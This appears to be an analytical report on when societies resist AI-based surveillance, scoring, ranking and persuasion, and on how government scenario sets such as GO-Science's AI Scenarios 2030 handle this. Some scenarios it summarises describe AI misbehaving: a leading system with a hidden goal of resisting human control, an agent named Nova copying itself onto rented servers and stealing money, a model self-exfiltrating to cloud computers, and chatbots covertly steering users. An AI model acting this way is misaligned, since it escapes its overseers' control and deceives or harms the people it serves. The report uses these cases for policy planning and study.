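# When societies resist and when they accept behavioural control by AI

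## What behavioural control by AI is, and what counts as resisting it

Behavioural control by AI is the use of AI systems by a state, a firm or another actor to steer what many people do, by watching them, scoring them, ranking what they see or persuading them. Much of it predates chatbots. A decade ago, lenders already approved small loans with no human involved, and search companies already chose which few pages, out of hundreds of thousands, most people would open. Governments now use related methods in bail hearings, immigration and welfare. Some societies have fought such systems in court or declined to buy them, while others have got used to them, and in some places people say they approve.

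Resistance means action by courts, legislatures, local governments, firms, groups or individuals that stops, limits or defeats the control. Accommodation means living with the control. People may approve of it, adapt to it or have no way to refuse it. From outside, having no way to refuse looks just like approval.

Control of any kind needs a loop of gathering information, setting a standard and changing behaviour to meet it, a division that the legal scholar Karen Yeung takes from the study of regulation in *‘Hypernudge’* (2016). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same loop as sensing, deciding and intervening, and defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. AI makes sensing and deciding easier, but intervening can still fail. A police force that recognises every face in a square has limited control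 over the people there if it has nobody to send.

### Four channels

Surveillance controls behaviour by deterring people. A driver who sees a speed camera brakes, whether or not the camera is working. Software that recognises faces or number plates extends this pressure from one stretch of road to a whole city, and attaches a name to each sighting. When people avoid lawful speech or assembly because they believe someone is watching, lawyers call this a chilling effect.

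Scoring controls access to services such as loans. When someone applies for a loan on a phone, software scores the application and uses the score to decide whether they get the money. Yeung classes fully automated decisions like this as coercive design, because the machine makes the decision and the applicant only supplies data.

Ranking is a gentler form of control because it forbids nothing. People can read as many pages of search results as they like, but Yeung notes that they rarely go past the first page or two, so whoever sets the order has considerable influence over what they read.

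Conversation is the newest channel for behavioural control. For example, a shopper might ask a chatbot which phone to buy and get a friendly, well-argued case for a brand that paid to be mentioned. Chaudhary and Penn (2024), in *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power*, note that language models can both lay out a person's options and argue for one of them, sometimes while playing a character the person trusts. They also describe "mirroring and steering", in which a company tunes a model on someone's writing so that its suggested phrasings feel to that person like their own thoughts. The paper surveys capabilities and incentives, and is weaker evidence of how much people's opinions actually change.

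### Coercion, manipulation and honest persuasion

Autonomy is a person's ability to form and act on their own reasons without hidden or coercive steering. Yeung's model case is a competent, fully informed person who thinks a decision through and could later justify it with reasons they endorse. People rarely make everyday choices this way, and Yeung discusses critics who find the model unrealistic. It still helps identify what each kind of influence damages.

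Coercion damages a person's ability to choose how to act. The victim of a gunman who demands "your money or your life" fully understands the situation and has an excellent reason to pay, but the gunman has removed any acceptable alternative. Manipulation damages a person's ability to form reasons, because it bypasses or exploits their judgement. Honest persuasion leaves both abilities intact. It may change someone's mind in exactly the direction the persuader wanted, but the person can inspect the reasons and reject them.

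The channel alone does not show which of these is happening. A chatbot can give someone accurate reasons to get vaccinated or flatter them into buying something.

Disclosure is a rough test for manipulation. Yeung gives the example of a cafeteria manager who puts fruit in front of the cake so that customers will eat better. If the manager also hangs a sign at the entrance explaining the arrangement and its purpose, the sign may well cure the manipulation. But it probably weakens the effect too, since these techniques "work best in the dark", a phrase Yeung takes from the philosopher Luc Bovens. She then imagines a social network whose terms of service announce that its feed favours certain political candidates. Users who read that and stayed might have waived their right not to be deceived. But people do not read such terms. One estimate that Yeung cites is that reading the privacy policies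 a person meets online would take 244 hours a year. Agreeing that a company may process one's data is also not the same as agreeing that it may deceive. Clicking "accept" is therefore poor evidence that users approve of being manipulated, and lawmakers who want to ban manipulation, as the EU has tried to in its AI Act, need a legal test that does not depend on it.

### Hypernudges

Placing fruit in front of cake is a nudge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term in 2008, defined it as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly altering economic incentives. Even small nudges can have large effects. When American employers automatically enrolled new hires in retirement plans but let them opt out, participation rose from 49% to 86%, according to research cited in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026).

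People have disagreed from the start about whether this respects autonomy. Thaler and Sunstein reply that no layout is neutral, since the fruit has to go somewhere, and that anyone may refuse. The philosopher John Danaher (2017), in *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, accepts the first point but finds the second somewhat weak, because the designers of an opt-out scheme plainly hope that nobody will make a choice.

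Yeung's "hypernudge" is a nudge that software continually adjusts using data about the person. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump is the same for everyone, so it slows an ambulance along with a speeding teenager. Google Maps suggests a route to an individual driver and, if the driver ignores it, works out another from the car's new position and live traffic. The person's behaviour changes the choices they see on the screen, the designer also receives the data on that behaviour for other uses, and trends across the whole population adjust what each individual sees. A speed hump also affects only a car or two at a time, whereas one change to a large platform's software reaches millions of people.

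Mills (2022), in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, argues that the speed of the feedback and the range of data behind it distinguish a hypernudge from other nudges, and that personalisation alone is not enough. A school district can personalise nudges with a short script that texts each student based on their progress with a financial-aid form. He therefore defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback, and lists three burdens it may put on people: avoiding it, understanding it, and being the subject of its designers' experiments.

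The burden of avoidance directly affects resistance. A driver who ignores a speed hump has defeated it, but one who ignores a navigation app's suggestion gives the app data that it uses to make the next one. Individual refusal, which is easy with an ordinary nudge, may not achieve much against a system that adapts in this way.

### Danaher's argument about rule by algorithm

Yeung worries mostly about companies. Danaher had asked the parallel question about government in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), and the words "resistance" and "accommodation" come from that paper's subtitle. He used "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so structure what the humans in the system can do. The term would cover ordinary uses of software, such as a tax agency letting it choose which audits to carry out.

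He sets privacy aside, as a separate problem with a large literature of its own. His concern is legitimacy, the property that a coercive public procedure must have if it is to exercise authority rightfully, and he thinks it depends both on good outcomes and on how the procedure treats people. The argument is short:

1. A legitimate decision procedure must allow people to participate in it and to comprehend it.
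2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits participation and comprehension.
3. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that even if experts decide better, a government owes the people it coerces reasons they can follow. Danaher uses Amazon to show how a system can work in ways that people can't follow. The company has stocked some warehouses by putting each item wherever a shelf is free. This saves space and time, and workers know roughly why the company does it, but nobody can find anything without the software. That may be tolerable in a warehouse, but Danaher thinks a citizen facing a tax audit must be able to examine and challenge the factors the system relies on, not just be told that it is good at spotting evaders.

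The second premise is factual and easier to attack than the first. Danaher gives three obstacles to building systems that people can understand: trade secrecy and official secrecy, machine learning, which produces rules that no programmer wrote, and the layering of each new algorithm on top of many older ones. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* replies that he may overestimate the problem, since many systems in use are fairly simple models such as decision trees, and researchers have promising ways to explain particular outputs of the complex ones. That is a fair point, but as Danaher had already noticed, an explanation that satisfies a trained engineer does not yet help the citizen with the tax audit.

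Danaher uses "resistance" to mean refusing or dismantling the systems. This seems impractical to him, because the technology is everywhere and people stop noticing it. More importantly, he thinks it may be wrong. Understaffed tax agencies catch more evasion with software, and smart electricity grids make better use of renewable power. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that taking discretion away from biased officials protects minorities. Danaher does not endorse that claim, since programmers can build bias into software, but he thinks careful design could make some procedures fairer than the human ones they replace.

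Accommodation, for Danaher, means keeping the systems while preserving a real human part in them. He examines four ways of doing so:

- Human review of automated decisions. Reviewers cannot check what they cannot interpret, and if the law allowed only interpretable systems, citizens would still depend on the few experts able to read them.
- Biomedical enhancement of people's reasoning. Modest enhancement might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but not the gap between humans and systems that sift billions of data points.
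- Sousveillance, in which citizens turn cameras and recorders on the authorities. This yields footage, and footage does not explain an algorithm.
- Partnership with one's own AI assistant. Most people could not build the assistant, so they would depend on whoever did. Chess was discouraging too: in mixed teams, top players tended to second-guess the computer and did worse for it.

Danaher concludes that human review combined with enhancement might just work, but doubts that the enhancement will come in time. A decade later, the two more practical ideas, human review and AI assistants, look weaker. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes human oversight in bail, immigration, welfare and child protection decisions as increasingly nominal. AI assistants have become ordinary products, and Chaudhary and Penn's account of why large technology companies want to stand between users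 and the web closely matches Danaher's worry about dependence, while naming the companies involved.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, disputes the first premise, arguing that opacity can make rule illegitimate, but only because it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of the obligations that those in power owe the public. For example, a claimant who cannot find out why her benefits stopped cannot appeal, and on this view the wrong is the loss of the appeal. Volkov adds that algorithms do not seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense, so critics need another ground for calling their rule illegitimate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), by contrast, treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy in itself.

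A Dutch case suggests that Volkov is half right. *The contractual vacuum* recounts that the District Court of The Hague ruled against a system for scoring welfare-fraud risk because its interference with private life was insufficiently transparent and foreseeable. As Volkov would expect, the opacity mattered because a right was at stake. But the right bound the Dutch state, which ran the system, so the court did not have to decide whether software can have duties to people.

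A system may meet no opposition even though it fails Danaher's test of legitimacy, or provoke mass protests even though it passes. Below, resistance and accommodation refer to conduct, such as what courts order, what councils refuse to buy and what people put up with. A law that forces officials to review automated decisions therefore counts as resistance because it limits the control, although Danaher discusses it among his accommodating solutions.

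### Who can resist, and what is at stake

Courts can halt a system. Besides the Dutch ruling, *The contractual vacuum* describes a UK Court of Appeal judgment that a police force's use of automated face recognition was unlawful, partly on equality grounds. Legislatures can ban a practice or attach conditions to it, and local governments can withhold money, permits or contracts. Suppliers can decline to sell. They also hold much of the evidence, because when a public body buys AI, the records a judge would need often stay with the supplier. Organised groups sue and protest, while individuals can opt out of a system, evade it or sabotage it.

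Officials inside the state also count as potential resisters, though software may be replacing the ones who could refuse. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on officials who disagree and delay, and that America's founders assumed such friction would exist.

Two outcomes are at stake. The first is preserved autonomy, which means that people continue to form and act on their own reasons. The second is authoritarian spread, the growth of authoritarian practice, whether because one country's tools move to another or because checks inside a democracy weaken. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* contrasts two cases that show why elections may not be enough to prevent this spread. Predictive policing raises the question of how a state uses its power over people. The Cambridge Analytica affair,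 in which a consultancy used Facebook data for political targeting, concerned the democratic process that is supposed to justify that power. Voters can remove a government that polices badly, but elections are a weaker remedy if someone has been steering how people vote.

A society can resist one channel of control and accept another, sometimes in the same law. The EU's 1995 data protection directive, since replaced, gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. This right was a form of resistance to scoring, with exceptions for contracts and for governments that provided other safeguards. As worded, the rule hardly applied to ranking, because a person who clicks the top search result has formally made the decision alone.

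## The UK government's AI Scenarios 2030: how a scenario set is built

The examples so far involve systems already in use, but governments also have to plan for AI that does not exist yet. One way to do so is to write scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures used to test plans, not to make predictions. In Britain, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) writes them for the whole of government. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, meant for departments working on anything from health to defence. None of them is mainly about surveillance or persuasion. They are still a good place to start because GO-Science explains how it built them, so readers can find the step at which a question like "would a court stop this?" was left out.

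### From 27 uncertainties to five stories

The method comes from an earlier set, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which the office developed in 2023 with over 70 experts from industry, academia and government. GO-Science began with 27 open questions about AI, such as whether anyone will be able to interpret the models and how much conflict there will be in the world, and grouped them under five headings: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. It calls these critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both very important to the outcome and uncertain in their course. The office was confident that the leading models would keep improving for a few years, so it treated that as background to every scenario rather than as a critical uncertainty.

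For each of the five critical uncertainties, the team wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On access, for example, either large technology companies own most of the leading systems, or start-ups and open-source developers have a much bigger share. GO-Science admits that this is unrealistically binary, but it keeps the number of possible futures manageable, at 32 (2⁵).

GO-Science then narrowed down the 32 futures by morphological analysis, which means listing the possible values of several uncertainties, combining them, and striking out contradictory combinations. To avoid having to read every future, it tested each outcome against every outcome of the other uncertainties, 40 pairs in all, and struck out pairs that could hardly occur together. Striking out one pair removes eight futures, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way. Thirteen futures remained,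 and experts voted on them to help choose the final five, which had to be diverse and interesting.

The choice of scenarios depended on judgement as well as arithmetic, because people decided which pairs were implausible and which futures were interesting. A different group could have chosen a different five.

A surviving combination also describes only an end state. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, points out that morphological analysis does not give the sequence of events leading to the conditions it finds. GO-Science dealt with this by writing a narrative for each scenario that covers the years up to 2030.

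The June 2026 update has six critical uncertainties, and now treats job losses and AI adoption as separate ones. GO-Science scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5 relative to what is plausible by 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI that is substantially better than today's. These scores allow 15,625 combinations, far too many to discuss in a workshop. GO-Science describes the update largely as a revision of the 2023 set. It rewrote every narrative, merged two of the old scenarios and added a more hopeful one.

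Under level of use, the 2023 list included "public involvement in shaping how AI is used" as an open question. The 2026 list includes public sentiment under adoption, but nothing on whether the public gets a say. This is a loss for a study of resistance, because a population can intensely dislike a system and have no means of changing it.

### The five futures

GO-Science scores its scenarios as follows. Higher numbers mean more capable AI, wider access to the best models, better security and so on.

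| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, and organisations often give AI systems little access or autonomy. AI systems are equally capable in Open Frontier, but models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best ones, so firms adopt AI cheaply and criminals get it too.

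In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote office worker does. People still direct the work, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies supply most users, employers replace staff on a large scale, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones.

In Take-Off, the most extreme scenario, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the leading system has acquired a hidden goal of resisting human control. People dismiss the warning signs because the United States and China are racing each other.

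Every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores 4 or 5 for adoption. GO-Science generally assumes that better AI gets used more, because it is more reliable and people trust it. It concedes that this could be wrong, for example if law or culture limits adoption. The set has no scenario in which very capable AI is available to a society that largely rejects it.

### Persuasion, dependence and trust

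The clearest case of mass persuasion is in Slow Burn, the mildest of the five scenarios. In this scenario, hostile states have deployed AI agents at scale before recent elections to talk persuasively with voters online, which erodes trust in democratic processes and in information generally. GO-Science does not claim that the agents decided an election. Slow Burn still scores 4 out of 5 for security, so a planner who looked only at the scores would miss this use of AI. The security scale covers whether AI systems behave as intended and how much damage malicious users do overall, and in Slow Burn defences mostly keep up with attacks.

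Dependence appears in four of the scenarios, and it worsens as AI improves:

- In Slow Burn, many young people rely on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and have less motivation to form human relationships.
- In Augmented Growth, many workers cannot do their jobs properly when the system fails.
- In Transformation Economy, people keep final approval of major decisions but override the AI less and less.
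- In Take-Off, they almost always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand.

The last two describe the decline of human review, the safeguard on which Danaher based much of his hope for accommodation. In these scenarios, people stop using it without any official abolishing it.

In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, GO-Science gives society the same AI and much better public services, but the public mood differs. In Augmented Growth, unemployment is stable and public trust in AI is reasonably high, though below trust in humans. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, there are large anti-AI protests, and AI becomes the decisive political issue. GO-Science seems to assume that people accept AI when it leaves them better off. That is plausible, but it leaves out Danaher's concern that people may object to a beneficial system because they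 cannot understand or challenge it.

Opposition limits the use of AI only in the two scenarios where AI progress slows. In Slow Burn, it deters some organisations from adopting AI and keeps AI out of some uses in health care, education and criminal justice. Cultural expectations have a similar effect in Open Frontier. Take-Off also has mass protests, but adoption continues. This pattern is partly built into the scenarios, because one of GO-Science's assumptions for those with high adoption is that public backlash has not prevented it.

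GO-Science writes little else about democratic institutions. An annex mentions reduced accountability from automated decisions and a loss of ideological pluralism as possible harms, but none of the six critical uncertainties concerns whether courts, regulators or the press are independent of the government. GO-Science itself warns that its uncertainties do not explicitly focus on effects on society and suggests that users develop these themselves.

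### Leaving out the government's response

The scenarios include no new UK government policy, an approach GO-Science called "policy off" in the first edition. This gives every department the same starting point and lets officials see what a policy would add. For example, to test a ban on covert AI campaigning, they need a future in which hostile agents are talking to voters and no such ban exists.

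The scenarios leave out government intervention, which makes them bleaker than any likely future. GO-Science wrote in the first edition that it was implausible to imagine the government doing nothing before 2030. It also deliberately left out any largely benign scenario, because most of the experts it spoke to thought a good outcome would need intervention. When a research company called Thinks discussed the 2023 scenarios with a small group of members of the public, participants held government and regulators responsible for the safe use of AI.

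Excluding government policy also excludes much of what counts as resistance in this report, such as a statute, a refusal to fund a system or a regulator's order. The rule would still have allowed a judge to halt a system or a council to cancel a contract, but no such event decides the outcome in any of the five narratives. AI Scenarios 2030 leaves out the usual route by which protest changes anything, so Take-Off and Transformation Economy do not show that protest is useless.

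The rule is also hard to follow consistently. In Augmented Growth, the allies that have agreed on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, so the most hopeful scenario appears to depend on British policy. In Take-Off, the US government controls access to the most advanced systems. Including American policy makes sense for a British planner, who cannot set it, but the scenarios then show state power over AI without most of the domestic checks on that power.

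### An illustration with sixteen futures

A small invented example, which is not part of GO-Science's work, shows what a set loses when nobody asks about institutions. Suppose a city installs cameras with face recognition to discourage protest. There are four yes/no uncertainties:

- Control works: people stay away from protests for fear that the cameras will recognise them.
- People can see it: residents know what the cameras do.
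- Institutions are independent: courts and the city council can rule against the government.
- Suppliers are concentrated: only a few companies make the software.

These give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, but two pairs of answers do not fit together. Control that works through fear cannot be secret, because cameras cannot frighten people who do not know about them. And where courts and councils are independent, a city-wide network would probably not stay secret, because somebody would ask about the contract or the budget. The second pair is implausible rather than contradictory, but GO-Science struck out implausible pairs as well.

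Each row below stands for two combinations, one with concentrated suppliers and one without.

| Control works | People can see it | Institutions are independent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept: a court or council can stop cameras that work |
| Yes | Yes | No | Kept: people know, and have nobody to appeal to |
| Yes | No | Yes | Struck: unseen cameras do not deter |
| Yes | No | No | Struck: unseen cameras do not deter |
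| No | Yes | Yes | Kept: a court or council can end a failed scheme |
| No | Yes | No | Kept: the scheme fails but the government keeps it |
| No | No | Yes | Struck: the network would not stay secret |
| No | No | No | Kept: the scheme fails in secret |

Removing six combinations leaves ten. In each of these, the number of suppliers matters. If only two companies make the software, the project could end if both refuse to sell, but a city with twenty suppliers to choose from can buy elsewhere.

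Dropping "institutions are independent" leaves three uncertainties, which give eight combinations, or six after removing the two in which control works without people knowing about it. "The cameras work and people know about them" now covers both a city where a court or council can have the cameras switched off and a city where nobody can. If the writers have also agreed to leave out official responses, they will probably describe the second city, and a simplification that looks neutral becomes a forecast of accommodation.

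The opposite mistake would be to strike the top row on the assumption that independent courts would never let such cameras operate. That is a claim about how courts behave, and it needs evidence from actual cases. Morphological analysis should remove only futures that are internally inconsistent. Removing futures that the scenario writers merely doubt would prejudge the question the analysis is meant to explore.

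Which combinations to delete also depends on the channel of control. For a covert chatbot campaign, "works" and "unseen" fit together well, since hidden influence often weakens once people notice it. Such differences between channels are hard to reflect in a scenario set about AI in general.

Some other scenario sets use who holds power as one of their axes. GO-Science encourages users to adapt its set, and the Department of Health and Social Care did so by assuming high AI capability and reinterpreting other uncertainties for its field. For example, it treated adoption as partly a question of whether the health system would get locked into a supplier's platform. A team working on policing could similarly add the independence of the courts as an uncertainty.

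### Doing without probabilities

GO-Science does not estimate how likely any scenario is. Abdelwahed and colleagues explain that in scenario planning, a plausible future is one that can happen, not necessarily one that is likely. Practitioners generally treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible.

A set of scenarios keeps planners from preparing only for the one they think most likely. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Preparations for it did not account for transmission by people without symptoms, a defining feature of COVID-19. With AI, planners have even less basis for choosing one scenario, because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude.

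A department with a limited budget has to decide which scenario deserves more of it, and a list without probabilities doesn't help. Such a list isn't neutral either. Mengesha and colleagues say that the composition of their own unweighted library becomes an implicit weighting. They cite the US government's 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. As a result, the list of capabilities that emergency planners drew from them was skewed towards terrorism. AI progress slows in two of GO-Science's five scenarios, so anyone who treats the five as equally likely is assuming a 40% chance of a slowdown without arguing for it. The health department left out both of these scenarios as less relevant to its purposes. That may well have been sensible, but it meant that the department, rather than GO-Science, chose which scenarios to consider.

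Detailed stories also tempt people to overrate them. Take a story in which a government buys a face recognition network, the software works, the police act on its matches, the courts allow it, and people stop protesting. Give each of the five steps a 70% chance, independent of the rest. The chance that all of them happen is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17, or about 17%.

Each step is more likely than not, but the whole story has only about a one in six chance of happening. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking a combination of events is more probable than one of those events alone. It's easy to make with scenarios, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely.

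In practice, the steps are rarely independent. A government that controls the courts probably controls the police too. If the first step has a 70% chance and each of the four later steps has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five happening is 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or about 46%. Even when the steps are linked, the whole story cannot be more likely than its least likely step.

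This arithmetic applies to hopeful stories as well. Opponents of the cameras need to prevent only one step in the chain of events, but a story in which a group sues, the judges are independent, the group wins and the police obey the ruling also depends on every step happening. Mengesha and colleagues note more generally that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as predicted. It is therefore sensible to use a scenario set to look for measures that would help in several of its futures.

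### Whether scenario exercises improve decisions

According to GO-Science, departments have used its 2023 scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. That shows demand, which is different from better decisions.

Shell is the famous success story of scenario planning. Abdelwahed and colleagues recount that in the early 1970s the oil company's planners wrote several scenarios, including one in which producing countries restricted supply. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption of that kind. But this is only one company, and nobody can know how Shell would have done without the exercise.

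There is little systematic evidence on how well scenario methods work. Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, reports a count of 23 approaches to creating scenarios, few of which anyone has tested for effectiveness, and calls for more experiments. Nielsen, in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, notes that earlier literature reviews mainly sorted the techniques into groups. This may be one reason for the lack of evidence. Oliver (2023), in *Scenario Planning*, describes the evidence that organisations successfully turn scenario work into strategy as "tenuous".

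Abdelwahed and colleagues describe as mixed the evidence for supporters' frequent claim that scenarios counter biases such as tunnel vision, which draws attention to familiar futures. Wright, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Scenario Planning and Foresight* that foresight tools can improve managers' mental models and challenge business as usual, but can also narrow what managers anticipate. GO-Science's set carries this risk, because officials who have rehearsed its five futures, in all of which capable AI gets adopted, may be less ready for one in which the public refuses it.

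*Looking back on looking forward*, the European Environment Agency's review of studies that evaluate scenario work, concludes that involving policymakers directly makes the results more valid and credible. GO-Science did this in its 2026 workshops, where contributors included the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice. This has a drawback when the subject is behavioural control, because departments responsible for policing and justice may find some abuses of those powers harder to imagine than outsiders would.

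Recent work has not established that scenarios improve decisions. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, cites organisations that have used scenarios to support acquisitions, but use alone does not show that these organisations made better choices.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested their software on past events. They gave it the relations among six countries as of January 2021 and had it generate every chain of up to five events that their rules allowed. The scenarios put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that were at war by January 2026. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but did not include the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.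 This is a better check than most scenario sets get, but the paper appeared after the events, so hindsight may have influenced the choice of countries and rules. The tests also measured only whether the scenarios covered what happened, and no decision-makers took part.

None of this shows that scenario exercises fail. Few people have run experiments to test whether they work, and for now GO-Science's set is best treated as a list of things to check.

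### Worlds or capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues raised a different objection in August 2026. They argue that *AI Scenarios 2030* explores possible worlds, but planners need to know what a government must be able to do. An official who reads that trust has collapsed or that an AI system is out of control still doesn't know which team to hire or which legal power to seek.

Their alternative starts from narrower crises, such as an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. Planners can ask who would detect this today, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone has the power to make the cloud company shut the machines down. The researchers define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed system, and rate each capability against a library of scenarios. They ask whether it would help, whether the government could improvise it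 in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be, and what harm using it might do to others.

The same approach would suit behavioural control. For a covert campaign aimed at voters, planners could usefully ask, for example, who can inspect the chatbot, who can order the company to hand over its records, and whether a court can act before polling day. GO-Science's sentence about hostile agents in Slow Burn gives planners a reason to ask these questions but doesn't raise any of them.

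That is roughly the defence of the broader scenarios. GO-Science presents them as a shared, deliberately general baseline from which each department can build something more specific. It offers three exercises for this: working backwards from a future the department wants, testing a policy in all five worlds, and introducing a sudden shock. Mengesha and colleagues concede that exploring possible futures may be a necessary step towards studying particular failures. They also checked their own library of crises against the GO-Science set and found that each crisis could occur in at least two of the five worlds, though most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

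The objection is still fair if a department stops at the broad scenarios. The narrower method also has the problem of choosing axes. The researchers sample their crises from three yes/no axes for each type of threat, and they acknowledge that a different team would define a different set of possible crises. Stating the axes lets readers see this bias but doesn't remove it.

Their axes for one type of threat, the concentration of power, include whether an actor is authorised to use AI for a given purpose. This is much closer to the problem of behavioural control than anything on GO-Science's list. In a pilot, they judged existing institutions less able to improvise a response to concentrated power, or to AI that has escaped control, than to biological and cyber threats. They had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and they treat the result as tentative. If a larger study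 confirms it, governments would have to prepare their checks on concentrated power before a crisis, because they could not count on creating them during one.

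## Scenarios that turn on who holds power and who can refuse

None of GO-Science's axes covers who could stop a government or company from using AI on people. Three other exercises come closer. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, varies how many organisations control the best AI. RAND, an American policy research organisation, varies both this and which countries gain from it. An essay written for Elon University in North Carolina directly addresses who can refuse.

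### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses, which depends on whether it starts to automate AI research, and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced systems. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present the same scenarios and explain that they developed them through expert consultation and morphological analysis, as GO-Science did. They concede that the two axes are not precisely defined. The number of developers is a poor measure of how concentrated power is. In one ending, five American companies lead the field but are rumoured to have quietly divided the market among themselves.

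Neither axis covers the public's reaction, so the writers had to assume one, and their assumption differs between scenarios. In the Big AI scenario, scepticism fades as AI assistants become useful. In Diplomacy, growing anxiety mobilises citizens just as governments become willing to listen. Diplomacy is therefore not evidence that public pressure works, because the writers assumed that it would.

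Diplomacy contains the set's most vivid picture of individual refusal. An AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly through phishing and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. The "AI-refusers", until then a small niche, begin to attract a broader public. They hold gatherings without technology and support businesses that guarantee human-only service, and for millions of people this becomes a way of life. The United States and China later agree to stop companies from publicly releasing more capable models, but keep developing them. In one of the two endings, the next generation of models runs only in a few secure data centres that companies share with defence departments and security agencies, and few consumers can afford access. By then, refusers can still avoid using AI themselves, but they have no say in whether an agency uses it on them.

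### One scenario, two endings

Big AI is more useful for studying refusal because its two endings start from the same situation and include the same demand from Brussels that American companies obey European law.

In the years before the endings diverge, AI agents become everyday assistants. Companies that had promised to stay free of advertising abandon that promise. Two of them sell video calls with artificial people designed to be empathetic and flattering, and some young users come to prefer these to real relationships. Psychologists report more cases of attachment and withdrawal, yet user numbers keep climbing, and switching to another provider becomes harder. The White House turns against open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because of fake videos of the president. Under pressure from investors, OmniAI, the leading American company that released such models, stops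 releasing its best ones.

In the first ending, The Agent Economy, the United States in effect bans the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of computing effort. The EU responds by requiring that any model developed with public money be open. A European company, NimbusAI, uses a new European computing cluster to train a model that can compete with American ones on most popular tasks. American lobbying in Brussels falters. One of the five big American companies carries out its threat to leave the EU, but the other four stay. Europeans who dislike the American assistants can switch to one that is slightly worse but more transparent.

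In Silicon Blackmail, the other ending, a presidential order bars cloud companies from hosting the training of open models above the same size. Its terms extend to other countries, and the United States backs it by threatening tighter controls on chip exports. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and steeper penalties, and two American companies suspend their services in Europe. The remaining three lobby for weaker rules and hint that they may do the same. The Commission refuses to weaken them, the companies begin pausing their operations, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital services running.

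The two endings differ partly because governments and companies make different decisions. Washington restricts what American developers may release in one and what anybody may train in the other. Brussels focuses on developing an alternative supplier in The Agent Economy and on punishing the existing suppliers in Silicon Blackmail. The companies either compete for European customers or leave. Luck also plays a part, because no official can ensure that NimbusAI's model turns out well, and the Centre itself calls the result surprising. The story also doesn't explain how Europe overcame the political disputes and permit delays that had held up its data centres a year earlier.

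The Commission stands firm in both endings. They differ in how much Europe loses by standing firm, which depends on whether it has a substitute for American AI services. An example with invented numbers shows how this one assumption reverses the ending. Suppose American AI services are worth 100 a year to Europe, and the weaker rules that the companies want would leave Europeans 30 worse off.

- With no substitute, losing the services costs 100. Giving in is much cheaper, and a Commission that refuses anyway does great damage.
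- With a European model that replaces 80% of their value, losing the services costs 20. Refusing is now cheaper than giving in, and the companies have threatened to hand their customers to a rival.

The law, the officials and the threat are the same in both cases.

A substitute lets people refuse a supplier, but it doesn't necessarily free them from manipulation. A European company could also sell flattering companions, for the same commercial reason. The Centre credits the European models with transparency, which would make hidden steering easier to detect. Competition might not make companions less manipulative, though, because users in this story seem to like being flattered.

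Spreading AI widely can also make it harder to resist. In Decentralised Mayhem, an ending to the scenario called Plateau, OmniAI releases a very persuasive model with built-in safeguards. Within months, a research collective removes the safeguards, copies circulate online, and disinformation campaigns flourish. Mass protests in major capitals can't reverse the release, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. A regulator dealing with five companies at least knows whom to order to make changes, even if it can't risk having them leave.

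### RAND's eight futures

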